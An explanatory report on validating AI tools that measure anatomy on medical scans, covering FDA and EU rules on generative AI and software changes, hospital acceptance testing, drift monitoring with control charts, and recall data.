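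The company needs to test the software independently, because the published evaluation isn't a substitute. Wasserthal and colleagues kept 65 scans for their final test. Even if none of those had produced a gross error, the true rate could still be as high as 4.5%. The Basel team also made its reference outlines by having people correct an early network's drafts, which saves time but can bias the reference towards the software's output. The company needs its own readers, who measure without seeing any output, and patients from hospitals that supplied no training scans. Public scans are risky test cases, because the developers of an open network may have trained on them.

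A company that builds a product on a free research network cannot write honest design records for decisions that researchers made years earlier. To complete the technical file, it can state its requirements, trace each test to a requirement, analyse the hazards and run a quality system from the day it takes over the code. The free network saves some engineering, but most of the validation work remains.

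### Asking a general-purpose model to measure

A doctor can now upload an image to a chatbot and ask how wide the aorta is. The chatbot runs on a *general-purpose model*, which was trained on all kinds of text and images and wasn't built to measure scans. Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence of how well such models measure. Their *MedVision* benchmark uses 22 public data sets to test how well models locate structures, estimate tumour size, and measure distances and angles. Off-the-shelf models did poorly, but further training on the benchmark's own examples reduced their errors considerably.

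Developers have replaced the models in that test several times since, so its results don't show how well current models perform. Current models may do much better, but some of the obstacles have little to do with model capability.

The file from a CT scanner records how wide each pixel is, but a screenshot doesn't, so a model given only a screenshot can only estimate the scale unless the image includes a ruler. A CT slice is usually 512 pixels across. At that size, an aorta 80 pixels wide measures 55 mm if the scanner covered a width of 350 mm, and 66 mm if it covered 420 mm.

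Repeatability is another concern. Unlike ordinary software, a chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question about the same file can produce different answers. Suppose five attempts on one unchanged image give 51, 54, 53, 56 and 51 mm. The standard deviation is 2.1 mm, without any variation from the patient's heartbeat, the scanner or the positioning. For a decision at 55 mm, an unbiased tool could have a standard deviation of at most about 1.2 mm from all sources combined. Averaging the five answers reduces the scatter to about 0.9 mm but does not remove a bias that all of them share.

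A number without a line on the image is also hard to check, so the radiologist has to measure again or trust it.

A capable model can avoid most of these problems by opening the original file, running a segmentation program and reporting the diameter that the program calculates. The evidence for the measurement is then the evidence for that program, including its 3 mm mode. The model could still choose the wrong series of images or the wrong settings, so a hospital would have to test the whole process, not just the program.

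Whether a chatbot is legally a medical device depends on what its maker claims it can do. A company that sells one for general use and doesn't promote it for reading scans has arguably not given it a medical purpose, but if the company does promote it for that, the software is a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from device law, but not software intended to analyse medical images. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, reports that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support could lead to wider use of language models in radiology. A model that works from the text of a radiologist's report might benefit from this, but one that measures the aorta on the scan would not.

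### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its first attempt at a general approach to devices built on generative models. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy. The FDA posed 26 questions in it, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), and the public had until 19 October to answer.

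The paper sorts risk along two axes. The first is what the software does, ranging from supplying information, through directing an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz compares this to ISO 14971, which considers the probability and severity of harm. A model that reports only "55 mm" would be at the low-risk end of the first axis but near the severe end of the second, because a wrong diameter can lead to an unnecessary operation or a missed one. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency hasn't indicated how much evidence each combination would need, or how the combinations correspond to classes I, II and III.

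The FDA is considering an approach to pre-sale evidence that it compares to the training and licensing of doctors. Developers would first run *benchmarks*, which are reusable tests of knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. They would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for example by having clinicians judge the software's answers on stored patient data, or through *shadow deployment*, where the software runs on real patients but nobody acts on its output. Lenz thinks this is essentially verification and validation under new names.

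Lenz also points out that manufacturers should derive acceptance criteria from the design requirements, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for software whose answers vary. This is a serious problem for a model that writes advice, because experts may accept many different answers. The problem is much smaller for measurement, because a diameter has a reference value and the 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging already explains how to set a limit and test against it. A manufacturer could apply that guidance to a general-purpose model almost unchanged, but would also need to have the model repeat the same measurement many times and include the variation in the error.

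Covington reads the paper as a sign that the FDA doesn't intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. Manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the *foundation model*, the general model it is built on, which another company often supplies. That supplier may update its model without asking the manufacturer. If an update made an aortic tool read 1 mm higher, more patients would measure above the surgical threshold, even though the manufacturer had changed nothing. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls. It also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, for device makers to refer to in their submissions.

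The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade in earlier guidance for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. It would be a poor choice for measurement software, because a developer can test diameter measurements on stored scans in weeks, whereas a hospital may not discover for years that an aorta was wider than the report stated.

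The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and exclude tools that don't meet the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Hospital and doctor groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

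Formal policy may not come soon. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance only years later. Until a policy exists, a hospital that lets staff take measurements from a general chatbot has no manufacturer to complain to and no stated accuracy to hold anyone to.

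## Checking the software in the hospital and after every change

A certified tool's stated accuracy was measured on other hospitals' scanners and patients. For example, Remedy Logic's Philips scans came largely from one low-field scanner model. No regulator tests a product on the buyer's scanners and settings. A hospital could do the checks below in about a month, the length of the site trial in the FDA's example model card.

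### A local acceptance test

A hospital that has bought a tool to measure the ascending aorta on CT should first check that its scanners and scan settings fall within the label. Regulation 892.2055 (eCFR) requires the labelling of tools it covers to describe compatible imaging hardware and protocols in detail. A supplier whose tool falls under 892.2050 may state less, so the hospital has to ask for the missing details.

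The hospital should check the settings recorded in its scan files, because staff don't always follow the written protocol. If 60 of the last 500 chest scans had thicker slices than the label allows, the tool would be outside its tested range for 12% of those scans. The hospital would then have to change the protocol or stop such scans from reaching the tool.

The hospital next tests the software on local cases that experts have measured. For example, two radiologists might measure the aorta in 50 patients (an invented figure), including some near the surgical thresholds, without seeing the software's results. The hospital then compares the software's measurements with the average of the radiologists' measurements.

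| | Manufacturer's test | Hospital's test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 50 |
| Readers averaged | 5 | 2 |
| Bias | +0.5 mm | +0.9 mm |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 1.5 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Limits of agreement | −2.4 to +3.4 mm | −2.6 to +4.4 mm |

The hospital's results are consistent with the manufacturer's, although they look worse. The 95% confidence interval for the local bias runs from 0.4 to 1.4 mm, which includes the manufacturer's 0.5 mm. Most of the extra scatter probably comes from the smaller panel of readers. If each reader's errors have a standard deviation of 1.4 mm, using two readers instead of five would by itself raise the scatter from 1.5 to about 1.7 mm.

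Fifty patients are enough to detect a large bias but not to check for rare gross errors. Even if none of the 50 has a gross error, the true rate could still be almost 6%, so the hospital has to rely on the manufacturer's figure for that rate. If the hospital splits the 50 evenly among three scanners, the interval for each scanner's bias is about ±0.9 mm, and a 1 mm problem on one of them could easily go unnoticed. It makes sense to test more patients on whichever scanner least resembles those in the manufacturer's test.

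Repeat scans are harder to get, because a second CT gives the patient another dose of radiation. The hospital can scan volunteers twice to test an MRI tool. For a CT tool, it can use a phantom, if the software accepts one, or patients who needed two scans within a few weeks for other reasons. Among 20 pairs of scans, about one difference should exceed the manufacturer's repeatability coefficient. Four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

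The hospital should write its rule for stopping before it sees any results, for the same reason that a manufacturer fixes its error limit in advance. A workable rule might be:

- Don't start using the tool if the local bias is more than 1 mm away from the manufacturer's figure.
- Investigate any error over 5 mm.
- Suspend the tool after two such errors in 50 patients.

If software makes gross errors in 1% of patients, a check of 50 patients has about a 40% chance of finding at least one, so a single error is weak evidence against the manufacturer's claim. The chance of finding two or more is only about 9%.

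### How a change of setting shows up on a chart

The acceptance test shows how the tool performed on the day of the test. Hospitals later replace scanners, update scanner software and change their protocols, and any of these changes can shift the measurements. Engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy, whether gradual or sudden, *drift*. The RSNA has doubts about monitoring after sale, so a hospital can't assume that its supplier would notice drift.

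Suppose that, after five weeks of use, a service engineer changes the setting used to reconstruct CT images from raw data. The new setting makes edges look softer, and the software draws the wall of the aorta 0.6 mm further out on each side. Every measured diameter is then 1.2 mm larger, so the bias rises from 0.9 to 2.1 mm.

This matters most for patients whose earlier scan used the old setting. If measured changes in a stable aorta have a standard deviation of 1 mm, the tool would normally report growth of 3 mm or more in about one in 740 stable patients. The extra 1.2 mm raises that to one in 28.

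To catch the change, a radiologist measures nine randomly chosen patients each week without seeing the software's results, and the hospital plots the average difference between the two sets of measurements on a *control chart*. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 1.8 mm, the average of nine has a standard deviation of 0.6 mm. The usual alarm limits are three standard deviations either side of the normal average of 0.9 mm, or −0.9 to +2.7 mm.

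| Week | Average difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 mm | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 mm | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 mm | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 mm | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 mm | 0 |
| 6 (new setting) | 2.0 mm | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2.4 mm | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.9 mm | 1.8, alarm |

None of the weekly averages exceeds 2.7 mm, so the simple limits miss the change, but the running total detects it. Each week, the hospital subtracts 1.5 mm, halfway between the old bias and the new one, from the average difference and adds the result to the total. If the total goes negative, it is reset to zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes 1.5 mm. Statisticians call this a *cumulative sum* chart. It would catch a shift of this size in about three weeks on average, compared with about six for the simple limits. If the hospital also keeps a matching total for downward shifts, each method would give a false alarm about once every seven years.

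The chart can miss a shift caused by softer images, because the radiologist measures the same images as the software. If the softer edge also leads the radiologist to place the wall further out, the difference between the two measurements barely changes. The chart is still needed to detect changes that nobody mentions, but a hospital that knows about a change of setting can avoid this problem by reconstructing the raw data from ten patients both ways and running the software on both versions. The patient, heartbeat and position are identical in each pair, so a 1.2 mm shift is easy to see. Staff have to do this soon after the scans, because scanners usually keep raw data only for a limited time.

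A hospital can watch for problems without taking up radiologists' time by tracking the share of scans the software rejects, how often radiologists correct its results, and the average diameter it reports. If diameters vary between patients with a standard deviation of 5 mm and the hospital runs 40 scans a week, the weekly average has a standard deviation of about 0.8 mm, so a 1.2 mm shift would show up within weeks. But a new clinic that refers patients with aneurysms would also raise the average, so a shift is only a reason to measure some scans by hand.

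### The FDA's change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if it changes the tool in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining the network can be such a change. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the change control plan, which the FDA authorises along with the device.

The FDA's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition of the same title. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan and six sets of examples as the earlier edition. The advice isn't binding, but a manufacturer must follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan generally puts the device in breach of the law, and the FDA can seize it.

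The first part of the plan lists the changes, which the FDA wants to be few and specific enough to test. They may improve performance through retraining, add compatible equipment such as new scanner models, or improve the software for a group of patients within the existing indications. The manufacturer also has to state whether the software will update itself or a person will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. If the manufacturer adapts the software to each hospital, the published error figures may not describe the version each hospital runs, so the local test becomes more important.

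The second part, the test protocol, covers the new data, the retraining, the performance test with its acceptance criteria, and the release of the update. The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes combined.

### Adding a scanner to a volume tool

Take the tool that measures the hippocampus on MRI. Its maker wants to add a family of 3-tesla scanners that the first version didn't cover, and could write this plan:

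| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Accept T1-weighted scans from the new scanner family |
| Data | 150 patients for retraining, and 60 others from different hospitals for the test |
| Test | Scan each of the 60 on the new scanner and on a listed one within two weeks, and compare the volumes |
| Limit between scanners | The whole 95% confidence interval for the average difference lies within ±2% |
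| Limit on listed scanners | Error against the experts no worse than the first version's |
| Release | New version number, notes for users, a way to return to the old version |
| Main risk | Retraining shifts volumes on the scanners that already worked |

The 2% limit is based on how neurologists use the tool. At the usual rate of shrinkage in Alzheimer's disease, a 2% difference between scanners could hide about five months of disease progression or be mistaken for it.

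If the 60 differences between scanners average +0.9% with a standard deviation of 3%, the confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 1.7% and the change passes. If the average were +1.4%, the interval would run from 0.6% to 2.2% and the change would fail, even though the average is within the limit. The manufacturer would then have to record the failure and leave the new scanners out. It couldn't relax the limit to 3% without going back to the FDA. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as one site using the wrong slice thickness.

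The December 2024 edition recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one. Suppose three successive updates each raise measured volumes by 1.5%. Each would pass a 2% limit against the version before it, but together they would raise volumes by about 4.6%, roughly as much as a year of shrinkage. The second update would fail the same limit against the original, because the total increase would already be about 3%. The law similarly requires competitors to compare a new product with the version of the predicate that the FDA cleared, before any changes made under the predicate's plan.

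The FDA also asks how a manufacturer will prevent data leakage if it uses the same test patients for several updates. A tool with yearly updates would need new test patients regularly, and recruiting 60 people who each agree to two scans is expensive.

The FDA's examples show when a manufacturer needs a new submission despite having a plan. The maker of software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays can add support for new X-ray machines under its plan, but needs a new submission to add detection of collapsed lungs, even if the software detects them equally well. A skin tool's plan can cover more smartphones but not a heat-sensing camera. In the example most relevant to measurement, a manufacturer of ventilator software made a planned change but needed a new submission because it had to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The maker of the hippocampal tool would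 also need a new submission if it had promised separate manual outlines and then let its experts correct the software's drafts.

The hippocampal tool would also need a new submission to predict dementia or to measure patients outside its intended population.

The FDA asks manufacturers whether users can decline an update, how the company could return to an earlier version, and whether it will rerun old scans and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. These are only questions, so a hospital that follows patients over several years should write the answers it wants into its contract. For tools under 892.2055, the labelling must include the version history. Each new version is a reason to rerun the 50 acceptance cases, which takes little time because the expert measurements already exist.

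### Changes under EU law

In the EU, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about any change that could affect the safety or performance of an approved device. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the notified body then decides whether to review only the change or reassess the device. The rule applies most directly to devices whose full technical file the notified body has certified. For class IIa software, the notified body examines a sample of files, so the manufacturer should agree with the body in advance on which changes to report.

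Hospitals can watch for a new product identifier. Johner Institute's *Design Change* cites the rule that software needs one when a modification, such as a new algorithm, changes its original performance.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, unless the provider planned the change and the notified body assessed it at the start. Device law contains no such exemption, but MDCG and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board recommend reading it as if it did, so that these planned changes wouldn't count as significant under either law. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* advises manufacturers to check any other change separately under each law, because a change can be significant under one and not the other.

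Hogan Lovells doubts that every notified body will accept MDCG's reading. The guidance isn't binding, and notified bodies tend to be strict because court rulings have increased their exposure to liability. The EU also has no detailed guidance on what a change plan must contain. MDCG expects any future guidance to build on work by the IMDRF. Until then, the maker of the hippocampal tool could use its American plan as a draft, but should ask its notified body before relying on it.

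Models that keep learning after installation are even harder to check. Hogan Lovells notes that a learning system can't meet device law's repeatability requirement if repeatability means identical output under identical conditions. Notified bodies are reluctant to certify such software, which is sensible for measurement. If the software changes itself between two yearly scans, the difference between the readings includes the effect of that change, and the neurologist can't separate it from shrinkage.

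The Commission's December 2025 proposal would add change plans to device law. Notified bodies would sort changes into those that need approval, those that need only notice and those that need neither, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). A manufacturer and its notified body could also agree on a change plan. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* that Nada Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer, said the idea drew on the AI Act.

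### Recalls, and errors that nobody reports

The best count of problems after sale is in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events, according to MedTech Dive. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A software recall often means a correction or a warning to users, and the product can stay on the market.

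Most of the recalled products had no clinical validation. That association may be partly due to other differences, such as device type or company size, so it doesn't prove that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. The timing of the faults is more informative, because many appeared soon after ordinary hospitals began using the products, when a local acceptance test would have the best chance of finding them.

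The other 94% of devices may also have errors. A recall starts only when somebody notices a fault, and small measurement errors are easier to miss than crashes. For example, the aortic tool described earlier reads 1.2 mm too high. If the hospital sees ten patients a year at each millimetre of diameter around 55 mm, about 12 more patients a year will get a reading at or above the surgical threshold. Each of those readings will be close enough to a radiologist's own measurement to look plausible.

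Even a clinician who suspects an error may have nothing to report. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they recurred. A radiologist who corrects a misplaced measurement line before signing the report has seen no injury. If no one corrects the line and the patient's aorta tears three years later, doctors will probably attribute the tear to the disease.

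In the December 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers with a change plan how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events. EU law requires manufacturers to report a significant rise in incidents that aren't serious, but they can count only the incidents that hospitals tell them about. A hospital that keeps a control chart can report a shift in the software's measurements to the manufacturer before any patient is harmed. If several hospitals reported the same 1.2 mm shift, that would be strong evidence of a fault in the tool or in a common scanner setting, which no single patient's reading could reveal.
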